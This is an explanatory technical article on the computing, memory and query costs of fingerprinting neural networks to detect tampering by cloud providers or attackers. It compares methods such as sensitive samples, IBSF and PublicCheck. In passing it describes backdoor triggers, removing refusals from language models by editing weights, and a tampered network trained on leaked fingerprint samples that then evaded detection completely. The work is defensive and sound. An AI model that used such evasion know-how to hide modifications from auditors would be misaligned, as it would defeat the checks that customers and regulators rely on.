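# The computational cost of fingerprinting neural networks to verify their integrity

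## What an integrity check verifies and where its costs arise

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. An integrity fingerprint is a set of inputs, outputs or values, derived from an approved network, used to detect whether a network running elsewhere has changed. Fingerprints are needed because many networks run on another company's servers, where the people who rely on them cannot inspect the weights.

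*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the situation that most later work assumes. A customer trains or downloads a network and uploads it to a cloud company (the provider), which hosts it and charges for each query. The customer keeps the original copy (the reference model), while the network that answers queries runs on the provider's machines (the served model). After the upload, the customer can only send inputs to the served model and read its outputs. Some months later, the customer wants to know whether the served model is still the one they uploaded.

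Customers of language-model services are often in a weaker position because they never held the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how the client requests a model by name and receives text. Nothing in that exchange proves which model produced the text.

He et al. made no assumption about who might alter the network. An intruder could swap the file during upload to the cloud or in storage there, and a dishonest provider could replace it to save money. The literature repeatedly describes five kinds of change, including fine-tuning, backdoors and bit flips. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, which usually changes many weights by small amounts. An attacker can use it to make a traffic-sign classifier misread stop signs but read every other sign correctly. A backdoor is a hidden rule that takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one face-recognition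 example, the network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same named person and identified everyone else correctly. An attacker with access to memory can also flip individual bits of the stored weights.

The main reason for the two remaining changes is to save money. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory and costs less to run. When He and colleagues cut the weights of a small image classifier from 32 bits to 8, the file shrank to a quarter of its size and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Replacing the model with a smaller or older one saves even more.

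Ordinary quality tests are poor at detecting changes to a model. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) replaced Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, with a model of the previous generation, and a standard evaluation still accepted 100% of the answers. Only a much weaker substitute, with 1.5 billion weights, produced a visible drop. A remote customer also can't rely on asking the provider for a hash, a short code computed from the model file, because a dishonest provider can return the hash of the original file and serve a different one.

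### Weights, passes and tokens

A computer answers a query by running a forward pass, in which it feeds the input through the network layer by layer, combining it with the weights at each layer to produce an output. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, but many services return only the most probable one, called the top-1 label.

A gradient lists how much an output would change for a slight change in each weight or input value. Computing it takes a backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input and uses the forward pass's intermediate values, so these must stay in memory. Only someone who holds the weights can run a backward pass. Checking a served model through queries takes only forward passes, while making a good fingerprint often takes hundreds of forward and backward passes for each input.

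Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). The service then picks one, appends it and repeats. A longer answer therefore takes more computation, which is not an issue for a classifier that returns one label per image.

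An integrity check that queries the model works because changing the weights changes the outputs, though usually by very little. Suppose a reference model gives a photograph a 97% probability of showing a stop sign. A small change to the weights might lower that to 96%, which leaves the top-1 label the same. Now suppose the photograph is adjusted, invisibly to the eye, until the model gives 50.2% to "stop" and 49.8% to "yield". A shift of a quarter of a percentage point is then enough to flip the label. The adjusted photograph lies next to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. It can serve as a fingerprint sample, an input chosen or optimized so that its output is likely to change if the model does. The sample's sensitivity is how strongly its output responds to changes in the weights. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep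 Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) uses gradients to search for sensitive inputs and needs far fewer queries than a check with ordinary inputs.

To check a classifier, the customer sends a handful of fingerprint samples and treats the model as changed if any label differs from the recorded one. An unchanged classifier always gives the same image the same label, which is why He and colleagues could report no false alarms. Language-model services normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unchanged model can answer the same question in two ways. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, point out that simply comparing outputs therefore doesn't work. Hardware also introduces small differences. Differences that come from hardware, software or sampling, rather than from a changed model, are benign variation. A check on a language model has to tolerate them while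 still detecting the changes it is meant to detect.

### Access to make the fingerprint and access to check it

The literature uses "white-box" for access to a network's weights and internal values and "black-box" for access through queries alone. These terms can be confusing for integrity fingerprints because one person derives the fingerprint from the reference model and another may later test the served model, with different access. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) classifies methods by access at each stage, which gives four combinations. The survey found published work for three of them, but no method that makes a fingerprint through queries and then checks it by reading the weights. This is unsurprising, since a person who can read the weights has easier ways to compare them.

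Fingerprinting methods usually require full access to the model to make the fingerprint, and only queries to check it. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) explicitly adopts this arrangement for image classifiers, and the *ESF* paper does so for language models. When such a method is described as "black-box", the term refers only to the customer's later checks. Making the fingerprint takes more computation and may require the complete weights, a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to hold them, and many backward passes.

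Some methods use only queries at both stages. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) is designed for a market that includes models delivered as sealed executable files and brokers who sell access to a model they did not build and cannot inspect. Bai and colleagues object that the practical advantage is negligible, because the owner has the weights and can make the fingerprint or delegate the job. Making it through queries also adds a risk that the network being queried has already been tampered with, in which case the fingerprint would certify the tampered version as genuine.

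This objection is convincing for the customer who uploaded the model. It is less convincing for a regulator or an ordinary client of a commercial service, who does not have the weights. They can still record how the service behaves on the day of an audit and test later whether it behaves the same way. Such a test establishes that nothing has changed since the audit, but not whether the audited model was the advertised one.

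An integrity check gives stronger guarantees when the provider agrees to take part. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) contrasts audits that a client runs alone, using the returned text, with schemes in which the provider commits to a record of its computation. One such record is an activation fingerprint, a compressed trace of the model's internal values during a query, which a verifier who holds the reference model can recompute.

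### Integrity fingerprints break, ownership fingerprints survive

Much of the work on fingerprinting networks aims instead to prove that a suspicious model is a copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by a partner's employee. Xu and colleagues cite the case to show why owners want a mark they can recognise. A thief can fine-tune the copy, prune it (remove its least important weights) or merge it with another model, so an ownership fingerprint has to remain readable after all of these changes. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) accordingly reports as a success that its marks persist through quantization and, in most of the models tested, through fine-tuning on two outside datasets.

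The same result would be a failure for an integrity check, because the customer wants the fingerprint to stop matching as soon as anyone quantizes or fine-tunes the served model. Researchers call a mark robust if it survives such changes and fragile if it doesn't. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) compares the fragile kind to an alarm rather than a lock.

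A fingerprint designed to prove ownership can miss changes that an integrity check should catch. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMmap, a leading ownership tool, on language models whose trained refusals had been removed by editing the weights. LLMmap generally identified the altered models as the originals, which is correct for an owner looking for copies but useless to a regulator who approved the version with its refusals intact. The paper's own method asks a model for random-looking sequences of two symbols and identifies it by how its output departs from randomness, which differs between models. On 237 configurations of 25 language models, this method identified the right configuration 77% of the time from 32 queries.

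The method did much worse with configurations it had never seen. When these made up a tenth of the total, it recognised 41% of them as new, and only 23% of the models it marked as new were new. An integrity check is closer to this task than to recognising known configurations, because a tampered model is by definition one that nobody has recorded. However, a customer with a single reference model has fewer candidates to confuse than a regulator with 237.

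Designers can partly choose how much change should break the fingerprint. Gao and colleagues describe "semi-fragile" methods that accept pruning, a form of compression, as harmless and flag only malicious changes such as backdoors. Tuning a method to separate the two is difficult, and a customer who pays for the full model may not consider compression harmless.

A deployed service adds instructions, tools, retrieved documents and software that edits the output to the model. *FLIPS* can distinguish configurations that differ only in the instructions placed before the user's question, because those instructions also affect the answers to its test queries. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* is therefore a little too strong when it says that fingerprinting is structurally unable to detect tampering with these additions because the model itself is unchanged. But an instruction that takes effect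 only for certain questions will pass a fingerprint check if the test queries include none of those questions.

### Three kinds of cost

Papers on integrity checks often report "efficiency" without specifying which process is efficient. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, the word refers to the time and memory needed to run the network in some works and to the effort of making the fingerprint in others. It helps to separate three costs.

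Generation cost is the time and memory needed to make the fingerprint, and it is incurred once for each version of the model. A method that cannot distinguish a malicious change from a legitimate update needs a new fingerprint each time the customer improves the network, and He and colleagues concede that their method has this limitation. Checking cost is the queries, computation or money the customer uses for each test. Generation can take far longer than checking. On a laptop with a GPU, Wang and colleagues needed 3,690 seconds to make ten samples of human faces by the sensitive-sample method, whereas a check with five finished samples from their own method took less than a second.

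Fingerprints have to be stored and distributed between generation and checking. The files are small, but they must remain secret from the provider, who could otherwise recognise them and answer with the original model. Bai and colleagues simulated an attacker who had obtained 1,000 fingerprint samples and trained a tampered network to keep the right labels on all of them. Detection fell to zero with the leaked samples, but fell by only about 10% with fresh ones. Several designs therefore rely on a trusted third party that holds a large pool of samples and hands out a few at a time.

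With *V* model versions a year, *G* the generation cost of each, *S* the yearly cost of storage and distribution, *N* checks a year, *k* queries per check and *p* the price of a query, the yearly cost is

*C = V × G + S + N × k × p*

Suppose a fingerprint costs $20 to make and $12 a year to store, and the customer runs a check every hour using five queries at a fifth of a cent each. These invented prices illustrate how the relative sizes of the costs can change.

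| Yearly cost | One version a year | A new version every week |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $20.00 | $1,040.00 |
| Storage and distribution | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Checking (8,760 checks) | $87.60 | $87.60 |
| Total | $119.60 | $1,139.60 |
| Share spent on generation | 17% | 91% |

For a customer whose model is stable, testing once a day instead of once an hour would cut the total computation by 70%, so it makes sense to test less often. With weekly updates, the same change saves only 7%, and the only saving worth pursuing is a way to make fingerprints with less computation.

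The formula holds only if samples can be reused. In *PublicCheck*, each user gets a given sample only once, to prevent the provider from learning it, so generation time grows with the number of checks as well as the number of model versions. A customer who sends ten new samples a day uses 3,650 a year. At the 369 seconds per sample that the sensitive-sample method averaged in the laptop test, generating them would take the GPU more than 15 days. At 1.2 seconds, the fastest setting of *PublicCheck* on face images, it would take 73 minutes. A model update during the year also makes the samples left in the pool useless.

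### When a check is practical

A check that takes little computation is not necessarily practical. The owner must be able to finish generating the fingerprint on available hardware well before the next version replaces the model. Each check should need few queries, because queries cost money and an unusual burst of them may alert the provider.

The more often a customer tests a model, the lower the false alarm rate (the share of unchanged models that a check wrongly flags) has to be. At a rate of one in a thousand, hourly checks produce about nine false alarms a year against an honest provider.

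Finally, the check must detect a useful range of changes. Its detection rate, the share of changed models it flags, means little without a list of the changes tested. Bai and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the network's behaviour on individual inputs, which alter the weights only slightly, were generally harder to detect than pruning or an ordinary backdoor. A method that detects every pruned network may still miss many of these attacks.

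## What theory predicts about computation, memory and query counts

The yearly cost formula takes *G*, the cost of generating a fingerprint, as a given number. A simple model predicts how it grows with the network and its inputs. Most methods start from an ordinary input and make it more sensitive in small steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Measured in time instead of money, generation costs roughly

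*G = m × T × (F + B)*

where *m* is the number of samples, *T* is the number of steps for each sample, and *F* and *B* are the times for one forward and one backward pass.

The number *m* includes samples that the customer discards. He et al. generated 500 candidates for each network, with up to 1,000 steps per candidate, and picked a few that worked well together. At their average of 3.2 seconds per candidate, a fingerprint of three images took about 27 minutes to make.

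### Model size

In the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass through a model with *P* weights therefore takes about 2*P* operations per token. During training, the backward pass takes about 4*P*, because it computes gradients both for the weights and for the values that pass between layers. A fingerprint search does not change the weights, so it can skip their gradients. Its backward pass then takes about 2*P* operations per token, and a whole step, forward and backward, takes about 4*P*.

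For a language model with eight billion weights and a fingerprint prompt of 50 tokens, one step takes 1.6 trillion operations, and 1,000 steps take 1.6 quadrillion. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish the 1,000 steps in 16 seconds. Training the same model on a trillion tokens would take 30 million times as much computation as those steps. The time per sample is proportional to the number of weights.

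These figures underestimate the computation needed for text. A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can, so the computer has to use the gradient to propose replacement tokens and then run extra forward passes to test them.

### Image area and text length

Most language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, networks that process their input as a sequence of tokens. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Some of its computation applies the weights to each token separately. The rest is attention, which compares every token with every other token, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens.

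The balance between the two depends on the width *d*, which is how many numbers represent each token. A standard transformer layer has about 12*d*² weights, so applying them to *n* tokens takes 24*nd*² operations. Comparing all pairs of tokens takes 2*n*²*d* operations, and combining the tokens according to the results takes another 2*n*²*d*. The ratio of attention to other computation is therefore

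*4n²d / 24nd² = n / 6d*

Bai and colleagues tested their method on ViT-L-32, a vision transformer of width 1,024 with 306.5 million weights and patches 32 pixels wide. The following are the calculated costs for its 24 layers as the images grow and the patches stay the same size.

| Image side (pixels) | Patches | Attention relative to other computation | Operations per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
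| 224 | 49 | 0.8% | 30 billion |
| 512 | 256 | 4% | 161 billion |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 17% | 722 billion |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 67% | 4.1 trillion |

At the usual 224 pixels, attention adds little computation, so the total is roughly proportional to the image's area. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the area grows 84 times and the computation 138 times. Attention would need more computation than the rest of the model combined once the image exceeded 6,144 patches.

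Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across an image and reuse each weight at every position, so computation grows in proportion to the image's area. If the layers stay the same, going from images 32 pixels square to images 224 pixels square multiplies computation by 49 without adding any weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes to fingerprint a convolutional network. A small network that processes large images can require more computation than a large one that processes small images.

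For text, *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer. In a language model of width 4,096, attention adds about 0.2% to the computation for a 50-token prompt and matches the rest of the computation only at about 24,600 tokens. The added computation is therefore negligible for short fingerprint prompts, but not for a check that hides its test question in a long document.

### Memory

The computer needs memory for the weights and for the intermediate values that the backward pass uses. The weights of ViT-L-32 take 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. A language model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and one with 70 billion takes 140 gigabytes, which is more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

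The memory needed for intermediate values grows with the number of layers, the width, the number of tokens and the batch size. Attention can add much more. Each layer of ViT-L-32 has 16 attention heads that each compare all pairs of patches, and a program that stores every result needs 4 megabytes for 49 patches but 26 gigabytes for 4,096.

Software can avoid most of this memory use. Modern attention programs recompute the comparisons in small blocks and never store the full table. More generally, a computer can keep the values of only a few layers and recompute the others when the backward pass reaches them, which adds about one extra forward pass per step. Compressing the weights would also save memory, but the fingerprint would then describe the compressed copy instead of the original model. For very large models, holding the weights is therefore the main memory problem. An owner who can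 run the model already has enough memory for them, but a small auditor may not.

### What a sensitive sample maximizes

The cost of each step also depends on the quantity that the search maximizes. He and colleagues derive theirs from the effect of a small change in the weights. Let *f(W, x)* be the list of outputs that a network with weights *W* gives for input *x*. If someone changes the weights by a small amount *Δw*, output *i* changes by approximately

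*(∂fᵢ/∂W) · Δw*

The first factor is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which the customer can compute. The customer cannot know *Δw* in advance, so the method drops it and looks for the input with the largest gradients:

*s(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²*

The double bars denote the length of the gradient, and the sum runs over all outputs. The search must also keep every pixel within its valid range and the whole image close to the original photograph.

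For example, if a one-layer classifier with two labels gives "stop" a probability of *q*, the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights is *q(1 − q)* times the input. *q(1 − q)* is 0.25 at the decision boundary and 0.029 for an image classified as "stop" with 97% probability, so the same small change in the weights moves the output 8.6 times as far at the boundary. Larger pixel values also increase the gradient. This fits an odd result from He and colleagues, whose fingerprint images for a one-layer face classifier came out brighter, with many pixels at the maximum.

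Dropping *Δw* leaves out the direction of the change, which helps determine its effect on the output. To a first approximation, a change at right angles to the gradient has no effect, however long the gradient is. Maximizing the gradient's length is the right choice on average if all directions are equally likely, but attackers do not choose directions at random. Someone who plants a backdoor trains the network to keep its answers on ordinary images. Fingerprint samples resemble ordinary images, so the change may well avoid the directions to which the samples are most sensitive.

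### Second derivatives and batches

The quantity *s(x)* is made of derivatives, so searching for an input that increases it requires second derivatives, which measure how those derivatives change with the input. Storing them all would be impractical. For ViT-L-32 and a 224 by 224 colour image, the table would have one row for each of 306.5 million weights and one column for each of 150,528 input values, and would fill about 185 terabytes.

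The search needs only the table's product with a single list of numbers, so it never needs the full table. A computer can get this product by running a backward pass through the calculation that produced the first gradient. Measured by matrix multiplications, each step then takes about as much work as seven forward passes for a single output, compared with about two for an objective that needs only ordinary gradients. Second derivatives therefore make each step take around 3.5 times as much computation, whatever the size of the model. They also increase memory use, because the intermediate values of the first backward pass must be kept for the next one.

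Summing over the outputs can take more computation than this. The published algorithm computes a separate gradient for each label, so a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 gradients per step. Adding the outputs together with random plus or minus signs and computing one gradient of the total would give the same answer on average, though with more noise.

He et al. reduce the work by including only the last layer's weights in *W*, because every attack they consider has to modify that layer and the output responds to it most strongly. Second derivatives are then not strictly necessary. The gradient for the last layer is the values entering that layer multiplied by a simple function of the output probabilities, so a programmer can write *s(x)* as an explicit formula and differentiate it once.

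Batching is a separate difficulty. GPUs are efficient when they process many inputs together, but standard software returns the gradient with respect to the weights as a total for the whole batch. If two samples have gradients *g₁* and *g₂*, the software returns *g₁ + g₂*, and

*‖g₁ + g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2g₁·g₂*

The last term mixes the two samples. A search that maximizes the total would adjust each image partly according to the other, instead of making each as sensitive as possible. Processing the samples one at a time avoids this but leaves much of the GPU idle when the network is small. Newer software can keep a separate gradient for each sample, but doing so for all the weights of ViT-L-32 takes another 1.2 gigabytes of memory per sample.

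Bai and colleagues avoid both problems with an objective that depends only on the output probabilities. They choose *K* labels and maximize −Σ *yᵢ* log *yᵢ* over them, where *yᵢ* is the probability of label *i*. This pushes the image towards a point where all *K* labels are equally probable, and each step takes one ordinary gradient. On ViT-L-32 they measured their method as 23 times faster than sensitive samples. This is much more than the factor of 3.5, and the loop over labels and the lack of batching probably explain much of the difference. The *ESF* method for language models also uses an objective that needs less computation.

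Bai and colleagues also give a proof that sensitivity rises with *K*. They assume that tampering is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction, and conclude that the expected sensitivity where *K* labels meet is log *K*. The proof is weak because they measure sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the old and new outputs, which equals log *K* at such a point even if nobody has tampered with the model.

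A more direct argument gives the same conclusion. If *K* labels are exactly tied and a random change disturbs them all alike, the original label stays on top with probability 1/*K*. One sample then detects the change with probability 1 − 1/*K*, which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. In Bai and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, with attacks aimed at individual images, one sample detected 35.7% of changes at *K* = 2 and 65.2% at *K* = 10. Both figures are below the prediction, as expected for samples that lie near the boundary rather than exactly on it.

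### Constraint solvers

A gradient search needs a starting image and may settle on a sample that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, instead used a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities or proves that none exist. They described the network to the solver neuron by neuron and searched for an image, close to a real photograph, for which the network's output would change by more than a set amount after a typical backdoor attack. A solver can handle almost any condition on the image, but it needs a description of the attack, because allowing for any possible change to the network makes the problem far too hard.

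The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The solver has to handle two cases for each ReLU, so a network with 60 of them has 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. Docena and colleagues shortened the search by guessing which case applied to each ReLU. They recorded how each one usually behaved on the training images, fixed all of them in that state and ran the solver. If it found no solution, they let the least predictable ReLU take either state and tried again.

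The tests of both versions ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and used networks that distinguished stop signs from speed-limit signs. The times for the guessing version allow 20 seconds per attempt.

| Weights | ReLUs | Solver alone | Solver with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,751 | 60 | 71 seconds | 111 seconds |
| 9,141 | 80 | ran out of resources | 65 seconds |
| 11,701 | 90 | found a sample | 264 seconds |
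| 12,021 | 100 | ran out of resources | 230 seconds |
| 15,101 | 120 | ran out of resources | 36 seconds |
| 25,051 | 180 | ran out of resources | ran out of resources |

Solving times do not rise steadily with network size, because a lucky guess can end the search early. Even so, the solver found samples only for networks in the table that are much smaller than ViT-L-32, which has about 20,000 times as many weights as the largest of them.

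Larger images make the problem worse. The images here were grey and 14 pixels square, so the solver had 196 input values to choose. Even at that size, the layer that takes the pixels as input has 5,910 of the smallest network's 6,751 weights and offsets. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a first layer that also had 30 neurons would have 4.5 million weights, about 300 times as many as the entire largest network the method could handle.

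### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is designed for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation and gradients are unavailable. It builds a statistical model of the objective from the inputs tried so far, uses it to choose the most promising next input, and updates it with the result. *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to the search for sensitive samples. Bayesian optimization needs no second derivatives and is less likely than a gradient search to get stuck near its starting point.

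The usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, predicts the value at a new point from nearby points. A²I²'s *Bayesian optimisation*, a project page from an institute that one of the paper's authors co-directs, explains that such models lose sensitivity in high dimensions. This happens because random points become almost equally far apart as the number of coordinates grows. For random points with ten coordinates, distances typically vary by about 19% around their average, but with 150,528 coordinates, as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, they vary by about 0.15%. The results of earlier trials are then of little help in choosing where to look next.

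Kuttichira and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds an image from such a list. The optimizer searches these lists instead of the pixels. This makes the search feasible, but the customer has to train a second network and can find only samples that it can generate. Some of the most sensitive images depend on fine adjustments to individual pixels, which compression tends to remove. For a large classifier whose owner can compute gradients, neither solvers nor Bayesian optimization seems to save computation.

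### How many queries a check needs

Checking cost depends mainly on *k*, the number of queries per check. Suppose each sample detects a given change with probability *q*, independently of the others. One sample misses the change with probability 1 − *q*, and all *k* samples miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Setting this equal to the miss rate that the customer will accept and solving for *k* gives

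*k = ln(miss rate) / ln(1 − q)*

| Chance that one sample detects the change | Queries for a 1% miss rate | Queries for a 0.01% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 917 |
| 5% | 90 | 180 |
| 10% | 44 | 88 |
| 50% | 7 | 14 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 |

In the table, reducing the miss rate a hundredfold only doubles the number of queries, whereas raising *q* from 1% to 50% cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 65. Using more computation to make better samples can therefore reduce the total computation if the customer checks often. For the attacks on individual images that Bai and colleagues tested, going from two labels to ten would reduce the number of queries needed for a miss rate of 0.1% from 16 to seven.

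He and colleagues provide a good test of the formula. They compressed a small image classifier and counted how many randomly chosen ordinary images it took to detect the compression. A miss rate of 1% required 126 images, and a miss rate of one in 100 million required 502. If each image has a 3.6% chance of revealing the compression, the formula gives both numbers to within one image.

Five sensitive samples missed the compression less often than they would if their misses were independent. A single sample missed it 48.9% of the time, which implies a miss rate of 2.8% for five, but the measured rate was 0.83%. This is probably because He and colleagues choose samples from their pool that together activate as many neurons as possible. When a neuron outputs zero for an input, that input can't reveal small changes to the weights applied to the neuron's output. The exact number of samples needed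 is less certain, because another experiment in the same paper needed eight to reach a 1% miss rate.

A check also needs more queries when the provider returns only the most probable label, because each answer carries less information. In the 2018 experiments, a single sample detected the change every time when the compressed classifier returned its three most probable labels.

Extra queries also bring more false alarms if the customer treats any mismatch as evidence of tampering. Different processors and compilers round numbers differently, so Docena and colleagues dispute He and colleagues' guarantee of no false alarms. In Docena and colleagues' smallest network, storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32 moved the output by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, while the backdoor moved it by 7.4 points, so a threshold of one point separated the two. Top-1 labels allow no such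 threshold, and rounding could flip the label of a sample placed almost exactly on the boundary. If this happened once in 10,000 queries, a check with 14 queries would raise a false alarm 0.14% of the time, or about 12 times a year for a customer who checks every hour.

### The limit on guarantees from queries

The formula assumes that every change has some chance *q* of affecting a sample. Suppose that nine out of ten tampered models change the answer to each sample half the time, and the tenth never changes it. The average chance of detection per query is 45%, from which the formula predicts that 16 queries will bring the miss rate below 0.01%. The true rate never falls below 10%, however many queries the customer sends. The very low miss rates that He and colleagues report have a similar weakness. They come from repeatedly drawing samples to test a few altered networks, so they measure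 how often an unlucky choice of samples misses those networks, not how likely a new kind of attack is to escape detection.

Choosing samples that activate different neurons reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a face-recognition network, ten selected samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons in one layer, leaving about a fifth untested. A better search for samples cannot eliminate the risk either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient set of queries will find it.

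## Measured costs on image classifiers

Formulas that estimate the computation needed to generate fingerprints leave out much of what determines running time, such as how well a program uses the GPU and how many steps a search takes before it settles. Bai and colleagues timed sensitive samples, PublicCheck and their own method, intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting (IBSF), on image classifiers with 270,000 to 306.5 million weights. They ran everything on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

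### How IBSF and PublicCheck find samples

An IBSF search starts from an ordinary photograph and the *K* labels that the classifier ranks highest. Each step changes the pixels to bring those labels' probabilities closer together by increasing the partial entropy, which is the sum of −*y* log *y* over the *K* labels, where *y* is a label's probability. The program then limits the total change so that the image still looks like the original.

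Restricting the entropy to *K* labels makes the search easier. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, tried to equalize all the outputs of three classifiers in 1,000 steps. The remaining spread, measured as the standard deviation of the outputs divided by their mean, was 0.07 for a classifier with 10 labels, 4.46 for one with 43 and 41.95 for one with 102. Equalizing the outputs for 1,000 labels would probably take far more steps.

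With two labels, the search ends with both near 37% and 26% left over for the others, because −*y* log *y* peaks when *y* is 1/*e*, or about 37%. The two are still tied for first place, so the image lies on the decision boundary. Three or more labels can't all reach 37%, so the best result for *K* labels is 1/*K* each.

Because PublicCheck has no access to the classifier's gradients, Wang and colleagues train an autoencoder, as Kuttichira and colleagues do, and search its compressed codes. They add noise to the code of a real image, rebuild the image and query the classifier, then repeat this with different noise to learn which way to move the code. The search ends at the smallest noise that changes the label, usually after fewer than 100 rounds. They then draw new noise around that level to produce images just inside and just outside the boundary, and discard those that differ too much from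 real images with the same label.

The classifier runs only forward passes, but each one is a query that may cost money. If a query cost a fifth of a cent, a search with 100 rounds of ten queries would cost $2 per starting image. Further samples from the same starting image cost much less because the search has already found the boundary.

The autoencoder also needs training, once for each kind of image. Wang and colleagues normally used 20% of each dataset for this. Using only 5% lowered the detection rate by less than two percentage points but made the rebuilt images worse. For ImageNet, Bai and colleagues used an autoencoder that other researchers had already trained, so their timings do not include the time needed to train it.

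### Seconds and gigabytes per sample

The tests used two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 10 labels and images of 32×32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and its images were 224×224 pixels in these tests. Each table cell gives the time and GPU memory for one fingerprint sample.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Images | IBSF | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
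| ResNet20 | 0.27 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 s / 0.07 GB | 1.32 s / 0.81 GB | 0.69 s / 0.89 GB |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 s / 0.17 GB | 1.48 s / 1.25 GB | 0.71 s / 0.91 GB |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.52 s / 0.24 GB | 3.71 s / 2.87 GB | 0.77 s / 1.47 GB |
| DenseNet121 | 8.0 | ImageNet | 1.57 s / 0.37 GB | 73.14 s / 3.11 GB | 4.71 s / 2.25 GB |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | ImageNet | 3.91 s / 0.82 GB | 141.36 s / 7.06 GB | 17.12 s / 4.21 GB |
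| ResNet152 | 58.2 | ImageNet | 4.82 s / 1.12 GB | 152.44 s / 9.21 GB | 17.24 s / 4.39 GB |
| ViT-L-32 | 306.5 | ImageNet | 8.41 s / 3.41 GB | 193.21 s / 14.2 GB | 18.12 s / 5.63 GB |

The original paper's caption assigns the top three rows to CIFAR-10 and the bottom three to ImageNet, leaving DenseNet121 unassigned. It belongs with ImageNet, because Bai and colleagues elsewhere name it as their ImageNet classifier. The number of weights confirms this. DenseNet121's last layer has about 1,000 weights per label, so the model has 8.0 million weights with 1,000 labels but only 7.0 million with 10.

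IBSF was the fastest method and used the least memory on every network. Sensitive samples took between 7 and 47 times as long as IBSF, and PublicCheck between 1.5 and 4.4 times. Bai and colleagues ran both of the other methods with default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues reported that PublicCheck took 2.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 sample with ResNet18 on a laptop GPU, which is compatible with the 0.71 seconds that Bai and colleagues measured on their faster card.

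### The effects of image size and model size

The two ResNet50 rows come closest to isolating the effect of image size. The models differ by only 2.1 million weights, which the 990 extra labels add to the last layer. Comparing ResNet50 with ViT-L-32 on ImageNet shows the effect of model size most clearly, because the images and labels stay the same.

| Change | Measure | IBSF | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck |
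|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 times the image area (ResNet50) | Time | × 7.5 | × 38 | × 22 |
| | Memory | × 3.4 | × 2.5 | × 2.9 |
| 12 times the weights (ImageNet) | Time | × 2.2 | × 1.4 | × 1.1 |
| | Memory | × 4.2 | × 2.0 | × 1.3 |

For all three methods, the larger images increased the running time much more than the larger model did. Several other things changed along with image size and model size, so these multipliers are not general scaling laws.

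The predicted 49-fold increase in computation holds only if the layers stay the same. Programmers usually adapt a ResNet to 32-pixel images by removing the early downsampling steps, which would shrink such small images to almost nothing. The adapted ResNet50 needs about a third as much computation as the ImageNet version. If Bai and colleagues made this change, the computation per step rose only about threefold, and a longer search must account for much of the 7.5-fold increase in IBSF's time.

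The number of labels also rose from 10 to 1,000. Because the published sensitive-sample algorithm loops over the labels, its running time should have increased at least 100-fold, even if the images had stayed the same size. It increased only 38-fold, which suggests that the code used a shortcut or took fewer steps on ImageNet. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using a fixed subset of labels, which would explain the smaller increase. The loop over labels may therefore account for less of IBSF's speed advantage than one would expect from the published algorithm.

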